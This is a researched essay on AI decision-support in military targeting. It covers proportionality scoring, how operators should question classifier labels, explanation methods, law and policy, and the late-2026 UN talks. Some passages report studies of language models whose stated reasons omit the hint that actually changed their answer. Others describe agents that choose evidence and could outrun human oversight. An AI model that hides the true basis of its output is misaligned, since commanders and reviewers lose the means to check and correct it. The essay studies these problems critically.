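Dorsey draws on the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, who separates systems that provide information from those that recommend a conclusion about proportionality. She considers the second kind unsuitable for three reasons. First, a model compares a new case with patterns in its training data, while the law requires a commander to judge the case on its own circumstances. Second, the idea of a reasonable commander comes from shared military experience and training, which correlations can't reproduce. Third, the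 decision involves placing a value on human life, which she argues people can do because they are themselves sentient and mortal.

Her first reason matters most in practice. Suppose commanders approved strikes on bridges in a hundred earlier cases, each with five expected deaths. This time a ceasefire begins at dawn, and the enemy has no plans to cross the bridge before then. A model trained on those cases may recommend approval because nobody recorded ceasefires in the data. Engineers could add that fact, but the next case may depend on another they left out. The third reason is harder to test, but the experiment suggests being mortal does not lead people to similar conclusions about how many deaths an attack can justify.

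### The case for more formal methods

Supporters of formal methods can cite the same disagreement among experts. If one officer would stop at 30 deaths and another at 200, a family's protection depends partly on who is on duty. Vestner predicts in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* that AI will make targeting law more objective. If it does, officers might differ less about proportionality and give more explicit reasons.

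Some of that consistency is possible without a formula. Suppose a commander refuses on Monday to attack a depot because the strike would kill four civilians, although it would silence the enemy's guns for three days. On Thursday he approves an attack that would kill seven civilians and silence the guns for one day. Software could show him the two decisions side by side and prompt him to explain the difference, without having to calculate how many deaths a day of silenced guns would justify. He may have a good reason, such as a retreat on Thursday during which a single day without shelling would save a battalion. If he doesn't, he can reconsider before anyone fires.

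A written record would also help reviewers. If the commander has to write down the expected harm, the specific advantage, how long that advantage should last and the alternatives he rejected, an investigator can later see what he believed at the time. Investigators need this information to apply the reasonable commander standard, and without a record they may have to rely on memories influenced by the outcome. But records can also encourage box-ticking, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from files that all list the advantage as "high".

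Kremnitzer proposes several ways to make the rule less vague. He would have commanders describe the advantage they realistically expect, not the one they hope for, and ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. He suggests using mock trials to work through example cases, since there is too little real case law to provide guidance. He would also permit an attack only if its advantage significantly outweighed the civilian harm, which is a stricter test than the treaty's.

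He suggests translating the advantage, where possible, into lives saved on both sides, so that both quantities have the same unit. Suppose a strike on a rocket launcher would kill four civilians, and the launcher would kill ten people if it fired. If there is an 80% chance that it will fire, the strike saves eight lives on average. If the chance is 30%, it saves three, fewer than the four it would kill. The answer therefore depends on a guess about the enemy's intentions. Many attacks also have no direct link to lives. To express a day's delay to a brigade in lives, staff would have to forecast the rest of the battle with and without the delay.

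### A score that was positive 44% of the time

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) show what a calculated score might look like. They used system dynamics, a method that uses equations to simulate how the quantities in a situation affect one another over time. In their invented scenario, a force plans a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defense network for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. A human operator and an AI system have an hour to assess whether it would be proportionate.

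In the simulation, the operator and the AI learn from each other for about 30 minutes, and the score stays slightly above zero. Then the operator's trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score falls. The score is positive for 44% of the mission window. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the attack fails the legal test and that the force should delay, replan or abandon it.

Their starting values, which they chose for the scenario, were as follows.

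| Assumed quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Operator's expertise | 0.50 |
| AI's competence | 0.40 |
| Shared awareness of the situation | 0.25 |
| Operator's trust in the AI | 0.40 |
| Authority delegated to the AI | 0.20 |
| Operator's mental workload | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty in the environment | 0.35 |
| Quality of the AI's explanations | 0.75 |
| Quality of the operator's labels | 0.65 |

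They also had to assume how strongly these quantities affect one another. For example, the AI's authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With the starting values, the AI's authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. If the weight on trust were 0.20 instead of 0.45, the initial rate would be 0.08, less than half as fast. No rule of international humanitarian law determines which weight is correct.

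The table doesn't give the number of patients who depend on the data links or estimate how many aircraft the attack would save. Maathuis and Cools give equations for expertise, trust and the other changing quantities, but no formula for the proportionality score. They explain that military advantage in the model is "partly authority-driven," which accounts for much of the result. When the operator stops trusting the AI, the AI loses authority and the calculated advantage turns negative. In reality, disabling the air defenses would help the pilots just as much whether or not the operator trusted the AI.

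The 44% therefore reflects the state of the simulated team more than the balance between harm and advantage. The share of time a score spends above zero is also not a legal test. A commander must decide whether the attack's expected harm is excessive, and the model's output on that question could change from "no" after ten minutes to "yes" after forty even if the hospital, the aircraft and the target stayed the same.

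Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it reproduces expected behavior, such as withdrawing the AI's authority when uncertainty is high. But they wrote that behavior into the equations, so the output confirms only that the program runs as intended. The method may still be useful for studying how trust and workload interact in a team. They propose adding live risk data and a probabilistic estimate of civilian harm. This would bring the model closer to the facts a commander needs, but someone would still have to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies.

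### Facts and verdicts

Software can forecast that an attack will cut power to a hospital for nine hours, or that the enemy will need three days to repair a bridge. Staff can compare both forecasts with what happens and find out how often the software is wrong. They cannot check the output "proportionate, 82%" this way, because no later observation can show whether the harm was excessive. A test could at most measure how often the software agrees with a chosen group of people, such as academics or military officers.

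Some outputs look like facts but include part of the judgment about proportionality. If a screen ranks three possible attacks by "efficiency," someone has already decided how much military gain offsets a death. If it puts a green box around every attack expected to kill fewer than ten people, someone has decided to treat that number as acceptable. Even a casualty forecast depends on choices about whether to include the injured and for how many weeks to count deaths from dirty water. A commander can correct for these choices, by asking for the injured as well or for a longer period, only if the screen shows them, and a green box alone does not.

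## What must an operator understand before relying on a classification?

An operator sees a pickup truck on a digital map labeled "vehicle, armed group, 0.91." Relying on that label means accepting that the truck belongs to the armed group and moving on to questions of law, civilian harm and proportionality. The operator can do this responsibly without knowing how to build the software, but they, or someone they can reach in time, should be able to answer nine questions about the label, because a wrong guess about any of them can lead to a bad decision.

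### Nine questions

1. What does the label mean, and who defined it? "Armed group" might mean that the truck carries a mounted gun, that fighters use it, or that it once stopped somewhere the group controls. Suppose the contractor who labeled the training data counted every vehicle that stopped at the group's checkpoint. A baker who has to stop there every morning would qualify, and a commander who takes the label to mean "fighters on board" might attack his van. The 0.91 is ambiguous too, since it could be the score for "vehicle," for "armed group" or for both.

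2. Which data produced the entry, and how old are they? The time on the screen may only show when the software last refreshed the map. If the image is four minutes old but the record that links the truck to the group is five weeks old, the owner may have sold the truck in between. A strike would then kill the buyer.

3. Which features drove the score? Perhaps the truck got a high score because it was driving at night without headlights. If aircraft have been attacking vehicles with their lights on, every driver in the district may have switched them off. An operator who knows that the score depends on headlights can disregard it, but one who doesn't may attack a family on the way to a hospital.

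4. How often is the system wrong, in both directions, in conditions like these? The operator needs the share of harmless vehicles it flags to judge an alarm, and the share of hostile vehicles it misses to judge an empty screen. Suppose it misses 40% of vehicles under trees and the group has five trucks in an orchard. If the errors are independent, the chance that it finds all five is about 8% (0.6 to the fifth power). A convoy commander who knows only that false alarms are rare might take one marked truck for the whole threat.

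5. Who set the threshold, and for what purpose? On Monday, staff searching for a captured pilot lower it from 0.9 to 0.6, so as not to miss any vehicle that might be carrying him. If nobody tells Tuesday's shift, officers will trust the marked trucks as much as they did last week, although many more of them are now harmless.

6. What has changed since the last test? The vendor may have updated the model overnight, or the group may have switched to motorcycles. Civilians change their habits too. If thousands of families have fled since the test, the roads may be full of pickups loaded with tent poles, which can look like weapon tubes from above. A commander who relies on the old error rate could order an attack on one of them.

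7. Are the supporting sources independent? The screen might show three check marks beside the entry, for imagery, phone data and past movements. If the phone data and the movements both come from one phone that the driver's cousin left in the truck, two of the marks represent the same evidence. A commander who requires three sources would approve an attack on the strength of a picture of a truck and a forgotten phone.

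8. What can't the system observe? "No civilians detected" may mean only that the camera can't see through the roof of the cab. If a fighter is driving his children to school, an operator who reads the message as "no civilians present" will tell the commander to expect no civilian harm.

9. Which alternatives did the software remove before display? Suppose an intercepted call reveals that a leader of the group is traveling in a white pickup. The software finds five white pickups, with scores from 0.86 to 0.91, and displays only the best match. At most one of them can be the leader's, and the scores barely differ, so the chance that the displayed truck is the right one is about one in five at best. The commander sees a single truck and a score of 0.91.

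Operators don't have time to ask all nine questions about every truck. But five of the answers are mostly the same for every entry, so staff can learn the label's definition, the error rates, the purpose of the threshold, the recent changes and the system's blind spots before an operation starts. The model cards that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has begun to issue could include much of this. The age of the data, the features, the independence of the sources and the missing alternatives differ from one entry to the next, so the screen has to show them or let the operator look them up.

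A label's definition can also contain assumptions that nobody chose. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, considers software that looks for threats by the way people walk or behave. If the training data included few disabled people, the software may flag a civilian who limps or uses crutches as a threat. Greipl adds that operators are unlikely to notice such a mistake when the output matches their assumptions.

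### Agreement and missing options

Few screens prompt users to ask about independence, and an experiment with used cars suggests that people don't ask on their own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people decide whether the asking prices of cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was correct.

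Participants were less likely to override wrong advice about a car when they could see that the two assessments behind it agreed. When the assessments agreed but the advice was wrong, participants who saw only the combined advice overrode it in 37.5% of cases, compared with 25.0% when the screen also showed the matching assessments. Showing people that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference. The participants were car buyers with no training in checking sources, but a row of check marks from one company's software could mislead intelligence analysts in the same way.

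Missing alternatives are harder to notice than false agreement because they don't appear on the screen. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice. In the "triage trap," the software has already removed the other targets, and the commander can only approve or refuse the one that is left. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes more time.

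Talbert describes a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's cameras for a role-player. The man left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down, and the software gave that camera's footage a low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognized his uneven walk. The analyst could recover the missed footage only because the system had kept it and the other sensor's data gave a reason to look. Talbert offers the exercise as an illustration, not as proof.

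### Working through "vehicle, armed group, 0.91"

The table shows how different answers about the pickup should affect what staff do with the entry.

| Question | Answer that supports relying on it | Answer that calls for more collection | Answer that calls for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Fighters currently use this vehicle" | "Linked to the group," with no details | "Has stopped at the group's checkpoint" |
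| Data | Image and link both from today | Link is five weeks old | Link belongs to a different truck |
| Features | A mounted gun that an analyst can also see | A route that fighters and farmers share | No headlights, where nobody uses them |
| Error rates | Low in tests in this district at this hour | Low, but only in another district | Most flags here have proved wrong |
| Threshold | Set for identifying the group's vehicles | Set low for a wide search | Adjusted daily to produce forty targets |
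| Changes | None that matter since the test | New camera on the drone | Group has sold its pickups to civilians |
| Sources | Image and intercept have separate origins | Two may come from one phone | All repeat an earlier flag |
| Blind spots | Analysts watched the men get in | Nobody has seen the passengers | Software guessed the position under cloud |
| Alternatives | No other vehicle fits | Two others fit, and a drone can check them | Four others fit equally well, and nothing can separate them |

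Suppose the staff learn that the label means "fighters currently use this vehicle," but the truck's link to the group is five weeks old. The score came mostly from the truck's route past a known depot. Tests in the district at dusk found that the software gives scores of 0.9 or more to 85% of the group's vehicles and 2% of other vehicles. About one vehicle in twenty there belongs to the group, so this truck has about a 69% chance of belonging to it, even though the screen shows 0.91. The old link is a reason to trust even the 69% less.

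The staff should therefore collect more evidence. Ten minutes later, a drone films four men with rifles unloading ammunition crates at a firing position. If that scene is twenty times as likely with one of the group's trucks as with any other, the odds rise from a little over two to one to about 45 to one, or 98%. The staff can now rely on the classification, although most of their confidence comes from the drone video and not from the software. If the drone had filmed a family unloading mattresses, they should have rejected the entry.

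One unsatisfactory answer can be enough to reject a classification. If nobody can find out what "armed group" means in this software, the staff don't know what the 0.91 is evidence of, and good error rates won't help. Other gaps matter less when people can check the truck directly. An operator who can see a rocket launcher on the truck bed doesn't need to know who set the threshold. Rejecting the classification also doesn't show that the truck is civilian. If it is speeding toward a checkpoint, soldiers may have to act on its behavior, and the software's label is of little help in judging that.

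Talbert would hide the 0.91 score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, so that the score does not influence it. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it. He points out that approval becomes the default if opening the evidence takes five clicks and accepting the target takes one.

### What explanations show

Developers often try to identify the features behind a classification by having software generate an explanation, such as a heat map that colors the parts of an image that affected the score most. To make a heat map, a program can cover parts of the image, as in the test on the whaling ship, or calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. If the brightest patch is on the truck bed, the operator knows where to zoom in, but if it is on the road, the model may have learned only that armed trucks often use dirt roads.

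Feature lists divide a score among the facts behind it. One common method, SHAP, is based on a game theory formula for sharing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose the pickup would score 0.30 without information on its route or headlights, 0.50 with the route alone, 0.40 with the headlights alone and 0.91 with both. The route adds 0.20 if added first and 0.51 if added second, so its share averages 0.355. The headlights add 0.10 if added first and 0.41 if added second, so their share averages 0.255.

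The two shares add up to 0.61, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.91. But an operator who reads "route 0.355, headlights 0.255" would not learn that most of the rise comes from the two facts combined, or that neither alone would bring the score above 0.50. The list also can't show whether farmers drive the same route in the dark.

A language model can explain a classification in a sentence, such as "The truck followed a known supply route without headlights, which is consistent with armed group activity." This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it can include facts that don't fit into a list of numbers.

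### Do explanations improve decisions?

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, reports mixed results. In one experiment, heat maps helped people notice that a model was relying on irrelevant details, but only under some conditions. Another found a risk that people would copy the AI's errors. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Those who had seen uninformative heat maps did worse than those who had seen no explanations. *From Transparency to Trust*, a doctoral project on explaining military object detection, describes the practical contribution of such methods as limited.

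Written reasons have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came on wrong predictions.

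Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations, and accuracy improved. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy therefore improved because people followed the AI more often, not because they caught more of its mistakes. Somebody who always followed it would have been right 75% of the time, while the most accurate group averaged 66.9%. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same tendency would have made decisions worse.

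Soldiers may also follow AI advice more readily when it comes with explanations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanation features made participants less reluctant to accept the system's recommendations and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Accepting recommendations more readily improves decisions only if the recommendations are usually right, and a more thoughtful evaluation can still be wrong.

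Explanations do help in some cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations helped very little because they contained almost nothing readers couldn't see for themselves. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it directs the operator to something relevant that can be checked, such as a tube on a truck bed, rather than offering an uncheckable phrase such as "consistent with armed group activity."

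### The reasons a language model gives

A language model's written reasons may also leave out what produced its answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

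*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 models with publicly available weights acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For hints about what the user believed, the overall figure was 53.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working notes that the models generate before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the answers themselves, so an operator who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

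In a targeting cell, the hint might be an officer's message that a pickup is "probably one of theirs." A model could change its label from "unknown" to "armed group" because of that message, then cite only the pickup's route and load. The officer would take the new label as independent support for his own guess.

These tests used exam questions, and the results depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young notes that three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, as more faithful than other models but "far from perfect." So the reasoning can be useful evidence, but an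 operator can't assume it is complete.

Staff can run a simple check that doesn't depend on the model's own account. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a statement is irrelevant to a conclusion if replacing the statement with its opposite leaves the conclusion unchanged. Staff could change "the truck stopped at the depot" to "the truck did not stop at the depot" and run the model again. If it still answers "armed group" and still mentions the depot, they should give that reason no weight. They could also delete the officer's message and see whether the label changes. Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, they would need to run each version several times.

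### When an agent chooses the evidence

In most of these examples, people decided in advance which data the model would use. An agent built on a language model can make that choice during the task. It receives a goal in plain language, divides it into steps, searches databases, redirects sensors, stores the results and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that this makes human judgment ineffectual in the parts of targeting where such agents work. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who says a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent might search every available feed, find traces of blue matching the hostage's clothing in three of them, and return a likely truck with its reasoning. Older systems could not do this because engineers had to program the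 goals in advance.

Four features make these agents useful, and she thinks the same features take decisions away from people:

- Initiative: the agent determines whether it has enough evidence and when to ask a person.
- Interpretation: it reconciles conflicting reports in ways that are hard to trace.
- Goal-directed behavior: it turns a commander's intention into smaller goals and can change their order.
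- Dynamic memory: it may treat two trucks that look the same differently because of something it recorded days earlier.

Davidovic then sets a minimum standard, that human judgment must form part of an ordinary explanation of why a force struck one target and not another. She argues that, apart from the mission's purpose, the best explanation is usually how somebody selected and interpreted the data. If an agent selects and interprets the data, a person who approves the result contributes too little to the explanation to meet the standard. She concludes that forces cannot justifiably use these agents to combine data and manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

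Her conclusion doesn't cover all military AI. She accepts that people can reduce some of the risks of object recognition software, so an entry from a fixed classifier could still pass her test. She also says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which she quotes, calls for agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

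One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people already exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She replies that its changing goals and memory leave those people too far removed from a particular strike for their intentions to explain it. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She thinks it would make so many decisions so quickly that a second AI would have to monitor it. The humans would then be judging whether the agents function properly, not whether the evidence about a truck is good. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

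The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor in a murder case. A police officer tells her that the suspect was near the scene and owns the kind of gun used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor decides to charge an innocent man, but the officer's choice of evidence explains her mistake.

The paper seems to have no published reply yet. Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* describes a similar loss of human judgment as AI becomes more autonomous, but attributes it to "the unstructured adaptation of human roles" and not simply to better technology. If that is right, armed forces could preserve some judgment by defining those roles more carefully.

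The prosecutor example shows why omissions matter, but it also applies to human staffs, since commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. But a commander can ask an analyst why the file doesn't mention a second truck, and an analyst who hid it could face punishment. An agent can also answer the question, though its stated reason may not be the real one.

Davidovic's conclusion seems too strong for systems that keep a complete record. Suppose ordinary software, outside the agent's control, saves every source the agent opened and displays every vehicle that fitted the description. A commander who sees four other pickups and sends a drone to check them has affected which truck the force attacks, and investigators could explain how. Davidovic herself recommends including components that no language model interprets. But using the record takes time, and forces want these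 agents mainly because they are fast.

### Is a good test record enough?

The argument about testing raises the broader question of whether an operator needs to understand a classification at all if the system has proved reliable. Pilots rely on altimeters and soldiers on satellite navigation, often without being able to explain how they work. Human analysts also can't fully describe how they recognize a type of truck. On the view that reliability is enough, a force should measure how often a system is wrong and stop asking which features it used. The weak results for explanations support this view, since a measured error rate at least shows how often to expect a mistake.

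The comparison between a classifier and an altimeter works fairly well for a narrow, physical label in familiar conditions, such as "tank" in thermal images of open desert. It works less well for "armed group," because two governments can disagree about who belongs to one, while everybody agrees what height means. A pilot also finds out on every landing whether the altimeter was right, but a force may never learn who was in the truck it hit, so an error can go uncounted for years.

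A classifier's error rate varies with the conditions, whereas an altimeter works in much the same way over a city as over a forest, with known corrections for air pressure. Testers therefore need results for each set of conditions. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless vehicles, they must test it on about 300 harmless vehicles without a false alarm, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. Three seasons, three kinds of terrain and two cameras make 18 combinations, so testing them all would take about 5,400 vehicles. A force that enters a new region at the start of a war is unlikely to have these results.

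An enemy can also learn what the software looks for and fool it with decoys. Talbert cites open-source reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces. Test results from before the decoys appeared would overstate the classifier's current reliability. Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. An enemy can jam it or send false signals, so soldiers who depend on it need other ways to find their position.

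For some outputs, no useful test record can exist. An essay in War on the Rocks asks how commanders could develop justified trust in an AI whose strategies may be brilliant but incomprehensible. Testers can check a thousand truck labels against the truth, but commanders can carry out a plan for a particular battle only once, and nobody can see how the alternatives would have turned out.

An operator should know which features a model uses as well as its error rate, because knowing the features can help the operator recognize when the error rate no longer applies. An operator who knows that a pickup's score depends partly on its headlights can stop trusting the score the first night that drivers in the district start switching theirs off. An operator who knows only the error rate would have to wait until testers or investigators had counted the new mistakes.

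## Which rules require human judgment, and from whom?

The law of targeting places its duties on people, whatever tools they use, and governments have added policies about how much human judgment certain weapons must allow. No treaty mentions AI decision support systems or requires an operator to know which features a model uses.

### Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duties of verification, precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack." The phrase covers the commander who gives the order, and probably the targeteer who selects the weapon and aim point. Whether it covers an analyst who only labels an image is less certain. It almost certainly excludes an engineer who trained the model two years earlier, with no particular attack in mind.

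Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, but it does not say who must act. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. For example, a technician might notice that the data behind a target list stopped updating an hour ago. Under the British reading, she has no duty to cancel the attacks because she can't, so her force needs a procedure for getting her warning to someone who can.

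According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, people must make the legal determinations themselves because they, not the system, have to comply with the law. They may use software to help. The ICRC mentions the computerized casualty estimates that some forces already use, and suggests tools that recognize protective emblems or alert troops to civilians. It objects to people acting as a "human rubber stamp" by attacking solely on a system's output, without considering the other information reasonably available.

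Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a 2026 CNN report, that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where a force may use AI in the process. A major who approves 40 proposed targets at 90 seconds each does not break any rule through speed alone. To show a violation, a reviewer would have to find a feasible check that she skipped. Her force could not excuse the omission by citing a time limit that it had created itself, according to *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN discussions.

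### Must lawyers review software that only advises?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a new missile, lawyers typically study test results on its accuracy and effects, then approve, restrict or reject it. The state does not have to publish their conclusion. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

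Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software is disputed. The ICRC considers software that influences how a force uses its weapons part of a "method" of warfare, and wants states to review it. On a narrower reading, Article 36 does not cover a program that displays a recommendation, because the program injures nobody and a person still chooses the target. If such a program needed a weapons review, maps, radios and weather forecasts might need one too.

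That objection shows that a line is needed somewhere, but a program that ranks people as likely fighters, unlike a weather forecast, proposes whom to attack. One error in it can affect every attack that staff plan with it. The ICRC's test, whether a system affects the use of weapons, would still leave some hard cases, such as the intelligence database behind the Minab strike, which held a false record but apparently didn't recommend anything.

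Even if Article 36 applies, a single review soon goes out of date, because error rates change with the terrain and the base rate, and vendors retrain their models. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for a new review when a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. If a force applied the same rule to decision support, replacing Claude in Maven would require a review, but changing the map's colors would not. Reviewers would also need good test data, and Human Rights Watch warns that forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them.

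### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. That version was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to leave their users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

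This requirement applies to the design of weapon systems. Maven Smart System passes proposed targets to people and doesn't fire anything, so the requirement doesn't cover it directly, though it may cover a weapon that receives Maven's targets. A weapon can also allow human judgment without anyone exercising it. A Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. Perhaps the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon.

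The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. Under its training clause, people who use military AI and people who approve its use should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration comes closest of the government texts to the questions an operator should be able to answer, but it isn't legally binding. Human Rights Watch objects that declarations of this kind are so abstract about "responsibility" that they may obscure the duties states already have.

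### From "judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out most decision-support systems.

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." It proposed that a person assess the legal obligations and that users limit the target types, area, duration and number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and people could deactivate it in time.

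By September 2026 the chair had proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Singapore made a related point about a proposal to preserve human judgment throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defense against threats that arrive within seconds and leave a person no time to intervene.

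The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but said they must control its effects in a specific attack. A crew might do this by setting an air defense gun to fire only at fast incoming objects, over open sea, for one hour.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether such limits are compulsory. Canada did not regard the listed measures as existing obligations, or as obligations that must all be met together. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary from case to case. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

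The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, after three years of work. The report kept the requirement for human control and judgment, but the United States, Russia and others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the design and development of weapons.

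One of the cuts affects how well users can understand these weapons. An early draft called on states to make the effects of LAWS predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use. The December draft omitted this, an omission that Human Rights Watch criticized in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). A similar requirement reappeared in the July draft, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve it, but the adopted text left it out.

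The definition of LAWS also raises a question about decision support. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted the report that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that attacks only such a group appears to fall outside the definition, while one that selects targets from among all enemy tanks falls inside. If software proposes the formation and an officer accepts it within ten seconds, lawyers could argue about whether the officer determined the target.

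The texts differ in their legal force and in what they cover.

| Text | Legally binding? | Covers decision support? | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57, Additional Protocol I | Yes, for its parties | Yes, whatever the tool | Planners and deciders verify targets and limit harm |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, but it is Pentagon policy | Only as part of a weapon system | Weapons allow "appropriate" human judgment |
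| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Users and approvers understand capabilities and limits |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | No | Mostly not | People keep control and judgment over autonomous weapons |
| ICRC position | No | Yes | People make every legal determination |

### What the November conference decided

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

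Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Any one party can block an agreement under the convention, so some observers want to move the work to another forum. States could agree on stricter rules there, but the countries that make most of the weapons might stay away.

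### US policy in 2026

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026. "AI is not making lethal decisions." Gen. Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, has said the command built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor is using it against Iran. At that rate, one officer approving every target would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work around the clock would each have a little over 14 minutes per target. Hegseth's statement could be true in either case, because it doesn't cover how much a person examines before deciding.

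The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which promotes AI agents, also directs officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Under such terms, vendors can't restrict lawful uses, so limits have to come from the law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic insisted on restricting some uses of its technology, which led to its legal battle with the department. The current approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors," Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN.

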